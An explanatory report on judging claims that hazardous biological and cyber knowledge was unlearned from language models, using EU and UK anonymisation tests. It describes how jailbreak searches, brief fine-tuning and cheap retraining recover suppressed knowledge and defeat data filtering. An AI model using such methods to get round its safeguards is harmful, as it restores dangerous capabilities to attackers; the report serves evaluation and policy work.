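# Applying legal anonymisation tests to claims that hazardous knowledge was removed from an AI model

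## What it means to say that knowledge was removed from a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text. Some of that text is relevant to making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and a model that has learned from it may explain how to do these things to anyone who asks. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can screen users' questions and the model's answers. Some also try to ensure that the model does not hold the dangerous knowledge at all. A claim that knowledge was removed is a stronger assurance than a refusal, because an attacker who gets past a refusal can still get the knowledge from the model.

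Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The WMDP Benchmark* that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user would need. (To jailbreak a model is to word a request so that the model answers despite its training to refuse.) The claim doesn't specify an attacker, but the paper's tests mostly assume one who reaches the model through an API, a connection to the developer's servers, and sees only its outputs. The paper gives some evidence that the claim holds against such an attacker. In an experiment with only two questions, an automated search for jailbreaking prompts broke the original version of one model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500.

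Someone who has a copy of the model can train it further as well as prompt it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on a model unlearned by the same method. Further training on just five examples of material meant to stay in the model raised its accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The claim that knowledge was removed may therefore be true for API customers but not for people who have downloaded the model, so it is incomplete unless it specifies who cannot recover the knowledge and what access they have.

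Access depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that anyone who receives the full model can copy it and examine it without limit, and that the developer cannot take it back. The provider of a query service decides who can use it and what it answers, and can switch it off. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, similarly sort attackers by their access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, a grey-box attacker also knows facts such as the model's family or the unlearning method, and a white-box attacker has the whole model. They say most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker.

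### Weights, removal and suppression

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the model reproduces the patterns in its training text. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It is cheap enough that people outside the large companies do it routinely.

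No particular weight holds a particular fact. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where an operator can find an entry and delete it. Nobody can do the same with the weights of a model, because what it learned from one document mixes with what it learned from all the others. This is why two quite different results can both pass for forgetting:

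- **Removal**: nobody can any longer recover the information from the model's weights.
- **Suppression**: the information is still in the weights, but the model does not normally output it.

Bogen and colleagues draw the same line but use the word removal more narrowly, for taking away the effect of chosen training data, which in practice means training a new model without those data. They warn against treating removal and output suppression as substitutes for each other. If a law requires the deletion of certain data, suppressing outputs will probably not satisfy it. Removing data, in turn, may not prevent an output. A model that never saw a certain telephone number may still produce it, because it has learned how telephone numbers look. Similarly, deleting a paper on designing viruses from the training data does not delete a general ability that the model builds up from thousands of harmless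 papers. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider it the main limit of unlearning as a safety measure that a model may reconstruct a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge that developers were right to keep.

Hazardous knowledge is therefore removed, in the sense defined above, only if nobody can get it back, whatever source the model acquired it from. Deleting the data is not enough to ensure this.

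Between suppression and true forgetting, Shankar and colleagues place "representation-level attenuation", where the traces of the knowledge inside the model are weaker but some remain. They hold that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which they define strictly as equivalence to a model retrained without the relevant data. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

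### Exact, approximate and heuristic unlearning

Researchers describe an unlearning task using two datasets. The forget set contains the content to remove, and the retain set contains the content to keep. Feng and colleagues distinguish three goals that a developer may have.

The goal of exact unlearning is a model equivalent to one trained on the retain set alone. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch, which researchers often treat as the gold standard. This is usually too expensive for today's largest models. Some procedures reduce the amount of retraining, but developers have to build them into the original training, so they don't help with a model that was trained without them.

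In approximate unlearning, the developer changes the existing weights and accepts a statistical guarantee. The changed model must be hard to tell apart, within a stated margin, from a model that never saw the forget set. This requirement resembles differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individuals in published statistics. Bogen and colleagues note that the proofs rest on specific theoretical assumptions and that nearly all of these methods come from simpler kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers. The methods do not carry over directly to language models.

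Heuristic unlearning comes with no such guarantee. The goal is a model that does not produce the content of the forget set, and the evidence for success is a test score. Nearly all work on hazardous knowledge uses heuristic unlearning because an exact guarantee covers only the training documents listed for removal. Nobody can list every document that contributed to a topic such as "how to make a pathogen more transmissible".

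### Filtering the training data or editing the trained model

A developer can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them, or try to remove the knowledge after training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested filtering with an automatic classifier that looked for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported a 33% relative drop in accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities. It tried filtering partly because information is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

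Filtering also leads to claims of removal, and some are stronger than the research behind them. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of a filtering study, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study itself, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reports resistance to fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The study's wording is more useful because it specifies how much fine-tuning the researchers tried. Such resistance may not extend to other kinds of model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that about 80 dollars' worth of computing undid the filtering of virus data in their largest model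 of protein sequences.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes justified publishing a model's weights by pointing to filtering. Yet EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, its summary of the filtering study it helped produce, observed that the providers who reported filtering had not described their methods, how much data they removed or how the model was affected. Its examples included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. OpenAI was more specific about the attacker. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and then measured the result.

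Developers can also intervene after training, by editing the finished model. The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark. RMU remains a reference point for newer methods, such as the one in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).

RMU works on activations. A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers, and after every layer the state of the computation at that token is a long list of numbers, the activations. The developer picks one layer, keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and draws a random direction *u* that stays the same throughout. Fine-tuning then lowers the sum of two quantities:

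forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here h(t) is the activations of the model under edit at the chosen layer, and h₀(t) is those of the frozen copy. The number *c* sets the target size of the new activations, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The forget set was research papers for biology and material from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The retain set was Wikipedia text.

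These formulas do not measure whether the information has left the weights. The edit changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The target also does not have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one that represents truthfulness. The edited models still unlearned, and they became more truthful on a standard test. This looks more like redirecting the computation than erasing anything, but that is an inference from how the method works and does not settle what an attacker could recover.

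### What a WMDP score measures

The usual evidence for a removal claim is a score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four answers, so guessing gives 25% on average. Experts deliberately avoided the most dangerous facts by writing questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and by taking out whatever they considered sensitive. To check whether this proxy works, Li and colleagues kept private 122 biology questions that were more sensitive, and found that their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

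They applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure the benefit for chemistry would justify the loss of general ability. They measured that loss with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with the same four-answer format.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after RMU | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
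| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the results for the first two models as near random. The biology part has somewhat fewer than 1,300 questions, so random guessing would score within about 2.5 percentage points of 25% about 95% of the time. All three models score above that range. The excess may come from leftover knowledge or from hints in the wording of the answers.

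Even a score of exactly 25% would not show that the knowledge was gone, because a model could also score that low if it had the knowledge but no longer turned it into the right letter. To address this, Li and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which is evidence against the crudest kind of suppression, where the answer can still be read easily from the activations. But the probes read the activations while the edit is in place, and RMU works by scrambling activations, so the results don't show what could be recovered from the weights if someone undid the edit.

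Later work gives more evidence that a model can score badly on a test and still have the knowledge being tested. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, researchers at Anthropic gave the WMDP cybersecurity questions to 23 unlearned models without the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning. Some of the 23 had scored close to 25% on the ordinary test. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly reports that standard tests suggested successful forgetting, while changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

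A score near 25% therefore shows that the model fails when asked directly in one format. That may be enough assurance if the user will only ever ask directly.

### The parallel with anonymised data

Data protection law has dealt with the same kind of claim for decades. A hospital that publishes patient records without names implicitly claims that nobody can recover the patients' identities from them. Regulators test this claim by asking who might try to identify the patients and what means that person is reasonably likely to use, since missing names alone are not proof. The same records can therefore be anonymous when one organisation holds them and personal data when another does. This approach suits models better than the law on deletion does, because it already works with degrees of likelihood. Barez and colleagues remark that legal rules treat deletion as all or nothing, while removal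 from a model is a matter of degree.

No existing law requires anonymisation tests to be applied to hazardous knowledge, so the case for doing so has to be argued. Data protection law protects identifiable people, and instructions for growing a virus identify nobody. A short search of research preprints and the wider web found no regulator or researcher who had applied the anonymisation test to hazardous knowledge in a model, though it may have missed some. In related work, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, discuss unlearning as a way of meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) reports a conventional test, in which researchers play a determined and reasonably competent attacker and try to identify people in a dataset, in this case one of internet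 searches. Brännvall and colleagues come closest because they apply the anonymisation test to the weights of trained models, but they test for personal data.

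## How regulators decide whether data is anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data. Companies can therefore share or sell anonymous data without meeting the GDPR's requirements, and regulators have reason to check their claims of anonymity because this exemption gives companies an incentive to make them.

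The basic test is in Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the GDPR. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an assessor considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation that holds the data or by someone else. The assessor judges what is reasonably likely by objective factors, such as the cost of identification and the time it takes, the technology available and how technology is developing. The UK kept this wording in its version of the GDPR.

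The recital does not specify whose abilities the assessor should consider. An intelligence agency may easily trace data to a person when a local council could not. The EU's Court of Justice has answered this question case by case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has turned the answers into a procedure in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), dated 7 July 2026. The guidelines set out the regulators' interpretation of the law. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the Board intends them to replace a 2014 opinion.

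### Three judgments on whose perspective counts

*Breyer* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, concerned German government websites that stored each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. The government couldn't tell from the number alone who the visitor was, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the information needed to identify someone. It was enough that the website operator had a reasonably likely way of getting the rest. German law seemed to offer one, because after a cyberattack the operator could turn to the authorities, who could obtain the name from the provider. The Court also held that an assessor may disregard means of identification that the law prohibits, or that would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality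 insignificant.

In *OC v Commission* (2024), the EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about a Greek scientist whom it suspected of misusing research funds. The press release didn't name her, but it mentioned her nationality, the size of her grant and her father's post at the university. The Court noted that the office had written it for journalists, including investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average person. Anyone assessing whether she was identifiable therefore had to ask at least whether such a journalist could work out who she was, not just whether an ordinary reader could.

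*EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the agency could match to names. The Court accepted that such data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of reversing the codes. But the agency lost on its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the agency knew who everyone was at that point, so for this purpose it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them.

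After these judgments, nobody can call a dataset anonymous without saying for whom, just as a removal claim has to specify an attacker.

### Listing the relevant entities

Under the draft Guidelines, the assessor first asks whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous.

Information can relate to a person through its content, as a medical record does, but also through its purpose or effect. For example, a car's service history relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In the EDPB's example of a street camera, many people in the street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs,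 but only one is doing both, so that combination identifies the person.

Because the answers may differ between parties, the assessor has to establish which parties matter. The EDPB calls them relevant entities and suggests starting with the people for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. If a company publishes a dataset for anyone to use, the relevant entities are everyone who can obtain it. If one organisation keeps the data securely and nobody else will ever get access, there may be only one relevant entity.

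People with no right to the data can be relevant too. Depending on the circumstances, the EDPB's list includes:

- rogue employees
- partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours of the people in the data
- investigative journalists
- domestic police and intelligence agencies
- foreign intelligence agencies
- unethical companies
- cybercriminals

These parties have different strengths. A neighbour will rarely get hold of the data but knows things about the person that a hacker doesn't. Domestic agencies have money, computing power, technical experts and legal powers to gather information. Foreign agencies may have the same resources and may not be bound by the laws that restrain domestic agencies.

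The assessor can leave out any party on the list that can't get access to the data, has no meaningful connection with anyone who can, and isn't likely to receive the data from them. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute holds a well-protected table of patients' diagnoses. The institute accepts that the table may leak over a long period, so it considers hackers, accidental recipients, public authorities and anyone they might pass the data to. It leaves out the patients' friends and family, because a leak is already unlikely and one that reaches them is extremely unlikely. This exclusion decides the outcome, because matching a patient to the table requires knowing that the patient is in it, and only people close to the patients would know that.

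Data can be personal for one party because another party can identify the people in it. If an online shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's instructions, the records are personal data for the agency too, because the shop can identify the customers. Otherwise companies could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing. But if a hospital gives coded records to an institute that does independent research, the assessor considers whether the institute itself can identify the patients.

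### The means each entity could use

"Means" covers anything from reading a document or searching the web to running a very complex analysis, and it includes help from others. The EDPB speaks of a chain of means when several parties' access, information and skills could combine to identify someone. The assessor has to estimate how likely the whole chain is to occur.

Hiring an expert is the simplest case. Suppose a company wants to share data with a business partner and finds in its own tests that a technique would identify people. The partner lacks the skill to use it but could easily hire someone who can. The EDPB concludes that the technique is a means reasonably likely to be used by the partner.

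If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and the assessor can't rule out that the next recipient could identify people by reasonably likely means, the data is personal for that next recipient. It is also indirectly personal for the party that passes it on. Doubt about what the next recipient can do therefore counts against anonymity.

To judge whether an entity is reasonably likely to use a certain means, the EDPB tells assessors to consider all objective factors, including five that it lists:

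- **The data itself**: whether it describes individuals or only groups, how unusual each record is, and how accurate and precise the information is.
- **The context**: where and how an organisation releases or uses the data, and whether there are effective and permanent restrictions on access.
- **Additional information**: what else would allow someone to identify people, and how likely they are to obtain it.
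- **Cost and time**: what it would take to get that additional information.
- **Technology**: what is available now and what developments are reasonably foreseeable.

Where the law itself gives someone access to the additional information, as in *Breyer*, that route always counts.

The cost of identifying people protects data less than it may seem to. The EDPB says most known identification techniques run in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, and anyone can rent the computing power for the more demanding ones at fairly accessible prices. Finding the additional information is usually the larger obstacle, when it is scattered or hard to get. The EDPB expects AI, and AI agents in particular, to make that cheaper too. It therefore advises assessors to leave a safety margin when they rely on an entity's limited abilities, and to check again from time to time.

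For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in reality, though it need not be zero. This applies to every person in the dataset, so a technique that works on one individual out of thousands is enough to defeat the claim. An attack counts as a success only if the attacker can rely on the result. In an example from the EDPB, an attacker who infers salaries at a large organisation and gets one of them right has not succeeded, because they can only guess which one is correct.

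### Motives, laws and contracts

The EDPB cautions against arguing that nobody would bother to identify the people in a dataset. Motives are hard to establish and may change, and people don't always act in line with them. Identification can also happen through accident or negligence, or because outside circumstances force someone to do it. The assessor should instead consider what the identified data would be worth to an attacker, in money or otherwise, and what risks the attacker would run, since both can be estimated without guessing at motives. A large gain can make up for the cost and effort of identifying people.

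The Court has said that a means doesn't count if a legal prohibition makes its use insignificantly likely. The EDPB points out that the parties in those cases were ones whom the law really did restrain. It starts from the assumption that people obey the law, and lets evidence overturn it. Such evidence may show that:

- the authorities don't monitor or enforce the prohibition well enough to deter anyone
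- the gains from breaking it may outweigh the costs and risks
- the data is especially exposed to illegal access because it lacks protection
- people have broken or circumvented the prohibition in comparable situations

The same legal prohibition can stop one entity from identifying people in a dataset but fail to stop another. In one example, a media company wants to give a public authority data that identifies people only when combined with records on the company's servers. Breaking into the servers is illegal, and the authority can be expected to obey the law, so the data is anonymous for the authority. But the servers' security is becoming outdated, hackers have broken into this and other media companies before, and some potential attackers are in countries where EU law doesn't effectively bind them. These attackers could intercept the shared data and then steal the matching records,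 so the data isn't anonymous for them. The company decides to improve its security before testing the data again.

A ban in a contract is weaker still, because the parties can revise the contract or disregard it. Many data-sharing agreements forbid the recipient to identify anyone, but the EDPB doesn't accept such a clause as equivalent to a prohibition by law. The clause can support technical measures if it is reliable, verifiable and enforceable, but the assessor has to examine how much difference it makes in practice.

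### The contextual and the simplified approach

The full test is difficult because an assessor may not know all the parties who could obtain the data, let alone what each can do. The EDPB therefore allows two ways of carrying it out.

Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines each relevant entity's access, information and resources separately. This follows the legal standard exactly, but the assessor may wrongly declare the data anonymous if an entity has means the assessor doesn't know about. The EDPB calls this error a false positive.

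Under the simplified approach, the assessor ignores the differences between entities and assumes that if a method works, somebody will be able to use it. The likely mistake is a false negative, in which the company treats data as personal although no relevant entity could identify anyone. The company loses some freedom to use the data, but this does no harm to the people the data describes.

The simplified approach is a voluntary precaution and doesn't change the legal standard. A company can use it to show that its data is anonymous, but a critic can't use it to prove that the data isn't. A critic who shows that a method of identification works in principle must also show that a relevant entity is reasonably likely to use it.

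The EDPB suggests that companies combine the two approaches. They can first ask whether identification is possible even in theory, and stop if it isn't. If they find a method that works, they can use the contextual approach to ask who could use it in practice. In the EDPB's example, a company finds that the demographic details in its dataset don't identify anyone by themselves, but would if combined with certain medical information. It then investigates whether any relevant entity could get that information.

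### No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference

With either approach, the assessor tests the data against three criteria. If the data meets all three, it is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to find out whether the failure allows someone to single out a person.

**No Record Isolation** means the data contains no combination of values unique to one individual. The more details a dataset gives about each person, the harder this is to achieve. The assessor can generally test for it using the dataset alone.

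**No Linkage** concerns matching the data with information from elsewhere. A table that gives each patient's sex, year of birth, shortened postcode and diagnosis contains no names, but another dataset may list the first three details with a name. The criterion is easier to meet if the information isn't recorded anywhere else and doesn't correlate with other records of the same person. Opinion poll answers may meet it if they come without demographic details. If a match is possible, the assessor applies all three criteria again to the combined information.

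**No Inference** means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns a single identifiable individual. It is meaningful only if it is liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the tested data rather than on general knowledge. One might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man called Connor likes green, but this conclusion comes from a fact about the population, so the statement remains anonymous. One way to check is to see whether the same inference can be drawn from data produced without the person's record.

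Totals and averages can also fail this criterion. Suppose a company publishes that it pays its engineers €550,000 a year in total. An internal report lists six engineers, five of them in a team paid €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, so the published figure is anonymous only for readers who can't get the internal report. The EDPB also mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models, which it had addressed in Opinion 28/2024.

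### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from the same recital and asks whether the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote". Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation has to assess whether a motivated intruder, someone who wants to identify people in the data, is likely to succeed. It has to assume that this person is reasonably competent, has access to appropriate resources, such as the internet, libraries and public documents, and will investigate, for example by questioning people who may know more or advertising for them to come forward. The tribunal that hears appeals over information rights uses the same test.

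The test assumes a motivated intruder, so an organisation can't pass it by arguing that nobody would try to identify anyone. The ICO recognises that some data attracts more intruders than other data, but it wants a thorough assessment even where the data seems worthless. For example, nobody may have an obvious reason to identify a customer from a supermarket's shopping histories, but a customer whose purchases point to a health condition could suffer a great deal of embarrassment or anxiety if identified.

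How capable an intruder the test assumes depends on the data. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) summarises the test in the ICO's 2012 code, which assumed an intruder with no prior knowledge and no specialist hacking skills or equipment. The ICO now warns that an intruder may use specialist knowledge or equipment, or commit crimes, if the data is valuable enough. For financial data, confidential files and other high-value data, it tells organisations to consider intruders with "stronger capabilities, tools and resources".

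Regulators also consider how an organisation releases the data. The ICO asks for very robust anonymisation before publication, because the organisation can hardly take the data back if someone finds a way to identify people, and it can't control what recipients do. If only a defined group receives the data, the organisation can consider what its members know and can do, and reduce the risk with access controls and contracts. It still has to allow for leaks and for intruders from outside the group. Publishing a model's weights and offering the model through an API differ in much the same way.

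However, the ICO doesn't require organisations to guard against every conceivable attack, and it doesn't treat a lucky guess as a breach. It gives the example of a bike-sharing service that publishes the approximate distance each bike has travelled. Someone who knows a keen cyclist may guess that this person rode a certain bike, but many bikes have similar totals, so the guess can't be made with any certainty, even if it is right.

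The ICO has marked this guidance as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, so details may change.

An organisation can apply the test on paper or recruit people to play the intruder. If it recruits people, the result means little unless the organisation describes what they had to work with. NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, includes a motivated intruder test of this kind. According to myctrl.tools' *SI-19(8) Motivated Intruder*, which reproduces the entry, those who run the test specify the intruders' inside knowledge, computing power, money, data and skills.

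### An intruder test on census tables

In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the Department of Health for detailed abortion statistics, and the Department refused to release counts below ten. In 2011 the High Court ruled against the Department, deciding that the statistics weren't personal data. Tudor and colleagues, who worked at the Office for National Statistics, say a key reason was that the Department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the individuals. In 2012 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommended intruder testing.

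The ONS tried it on tables from the 2011 census before publishing them. Some of the tables described areas with as few as 40 households, which made many counts very small. To protect people, the ONS had swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. If a table showed one widowed man of a certain age in an area, he might really live there or he might come from another district, so an intruder could guess correctly but couldn't be sure. The ONS called this "sufficient uncertainty" and took it to mean, at a minimum, that most claims to have identified someone should be wrong.

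Eighteen people played the intruder. They all had to be ONS staff or contractors, because anyone who saw the unpublished tables needed security clearance. Only two had significant experience in protecting statistics against disclosure. Each of the 18 chose an area, usually one they knew, and after a 20-minute briefing spent about three and a half hours with the tables. The ONS had prepared 89 tables, choosing the kinds most likely to reveal someone's identity. The testers also had a second laptop with internet access, a guide to finding people online and up to £50 for websites that charge for personal details.

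They looked for themselves, people they knew, and strangers they could find through public information. For each claim, they recorded a name and address, the place in the table and how confident they were. The ONS then traced the table entry back to the original census form and checked whether the name and address matched.

The testers made more than 50 claims. Two of the 18 made none.

| Tester's confidence | Share of claims that were correct |
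|---|---|
| 0–19% (complete guess) | 0% |
| 20–39% (bit of a guess) | 11% |
| 40–59% (not quite sure) | 38% |
| 60–79% (fairly sure) | 67% |
| 80–100% (absolutely sure) | 47% |

About 45% of the claims were correct, so the tables met the ONS's minimum. Testers were right more often about themselves and their families (61%) than about neighbours (36%). Some failed to find themselves because they had forgotten what they put on the form. All but one of the claims concerned people the testers said they knew, and the only claim that started from information on the internet was wrong. In very few cases, testers inferred something new about a person, which was the outcome the ONS most wanted to prevent, and some of those inferences were false.

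Tudor and colleagues conclude that it was virtually impossible to identify anyone in these tables without knowing them personally, and the ICO endorsed the work. The test supports this conclusion for a curious member of the public who spends an afternoon trying. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker with more time, all the published tables and a large private database to match them against. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge the short sessions, the small number of areas, the selection of tables and the fact that the testers worked for the ONS. The testers also made few claims, so the drop among the most confident testers may be due to chance.

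The pass mark is open to question too. Testers who were fairly sure of their claims were right two times out of three. Under the EDPB's draft, one reliable identification is enough to defeat a claim of anonymity, even if most of the testers' claims were wrong. The outcome then depends largely on whether finding your own household in a table counts as an identification.

The ONS used the results to decide which tables to review before publication. Testers had relied heavily on tables that combined age and sex, for example. For the 2021 census, the ONS again exchanged the records of some households, this time between 7% and 10% of them, and also made small random changes to around 14% of the counts in a typical dataset. It doesn't reveal exactly how it chose the households, because this additional information could help intruders undo the protection. Intruder tests remain part of official practice.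 The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* suggests them when statisticians link survey data with administrative records.

### The two American routes for health data

US law offers a way to avoid most of this judgement. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects medical information held by healthcare providers and insurers, and its Privacy Rule gives them two ways to show that data no longer identifies patients.

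The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers, email addresses, social security numbers and full-face photographs. It must reduce dates to the year and put all ages above 89 into a single group. It must also remove places smaller than a state, but it can keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Finally, the organisation must have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify a patient.

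Under the alternative, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical and scientific experience determines that the risk of identification is "very small", taking into account other information reasonably available to the recipient. The expert has to document the methods and results. The rule doesn't set a number for "very small".

Safe Harbor is cheap, and two people who apply it to the same data should reach the same answer. But it does not consider who receives the data or what else they know. A patient with a very rare disease may be recognisable from the diagnosis, the state and the year, and neither the diagnosis nor the state is on the list of identifiers to remove. Expert Determination deals with such cases and is much closer to the European test, but it is narrower in one respect, because the expert considers an "anticipated recipient" while the EDPB also considers thieves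 and other unplanned recipients.

A developer who relies on a WMDP score to prove that hazardous knowledge was removed is using something like Safe Harbor. The score measures how well the model answers a fixed list of questions, and it does not depend on who has the model or what they might do with it.

### Whether the EU test will change

The EDPB accepted comments on its draft Guidelines until 30 October and, as far as a search could establish, had not finalised them by early December 2026.

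The EU's legal definition of personal data is also under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Commission wanted to amend the GDPR so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, objected. They thought a definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed a plan to let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

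The member states also rejected the new definition. Their common position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. A September draft of these rules, described in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026), would not treat pseudonymised data as personal data for an organisation that can't identify the individual. The Court had already accepted something close to this in *EDPS v SRB*, so the draft would change the test less than the Commission's proposal would.

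The European Parliament had not agreed its own position when White reported on the Council's, and the two can't start negotiating until it has. The privacy organisation noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament on the GDPR and online tracking alone. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a coalition that included the French human rights league was still urging legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current definition and the Court's three judgments continue to apply.

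## How the anonymity test is applied to AI models

Regulators developed the anonymity test for datasets, whose records an assessor can inspect individually. A language model stores weights instead of records, so data protection authorities have had to decide whether weights can hold personal data and how a developer could show that they don't. Their answer is the closest legal precedent for judging a claim that hazardous knowledge was removed from a model, although it concerns personal data.

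In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous once training is over. The EDPB replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such a model is not always anonymous and that authorities have to assess each one separately. Authorities should take the utmost account of the opinion when they investigate, but it is the regulators' reading of the law, not a court judgment.

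### When weights count as personal data

Models designed to provide personal data cannot be anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a model built to answer questions about particular people in its training data.

A model that nobody designed to reveal anything about the people in its training data is a harder case. The EDPB considers that information about them may still remain "absorbed" in the weights. This information is stored as mathematical relationships and may differ from the original text, but someone may still be able to extract it. As with datasets, the legal test is whether anyone can obtain the information by means reasonably likely to be used, regardless of its format.

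A model is anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely:

- **Direct extraction**: someone obtains personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface.
- **Retrieval through queries**: someone obtains personal data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

As with datasets, this has to be true for every person whose data went into training. Direct extraction includes probabilistic extraction, where the data comes out only some of the time.

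A developer that offers its model only through an API still has to consider direct extraction. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and its unintended reuse or disclosure, which would cover a leak of the weights. It also notes that some measures make it harder to get personal data by querying a model but may do nothing against a person with direct access. These measures count as suppression in this report, so suppression alone can pass the test only if nobody who might extract the data is reasonably likely to get access to the weights.

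The amount of testing depends on who can use the model. An unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods on a public model, while only employees can use an internal one. Authorities may therefore expect different levels of resistance to attack for the two kinds of model.

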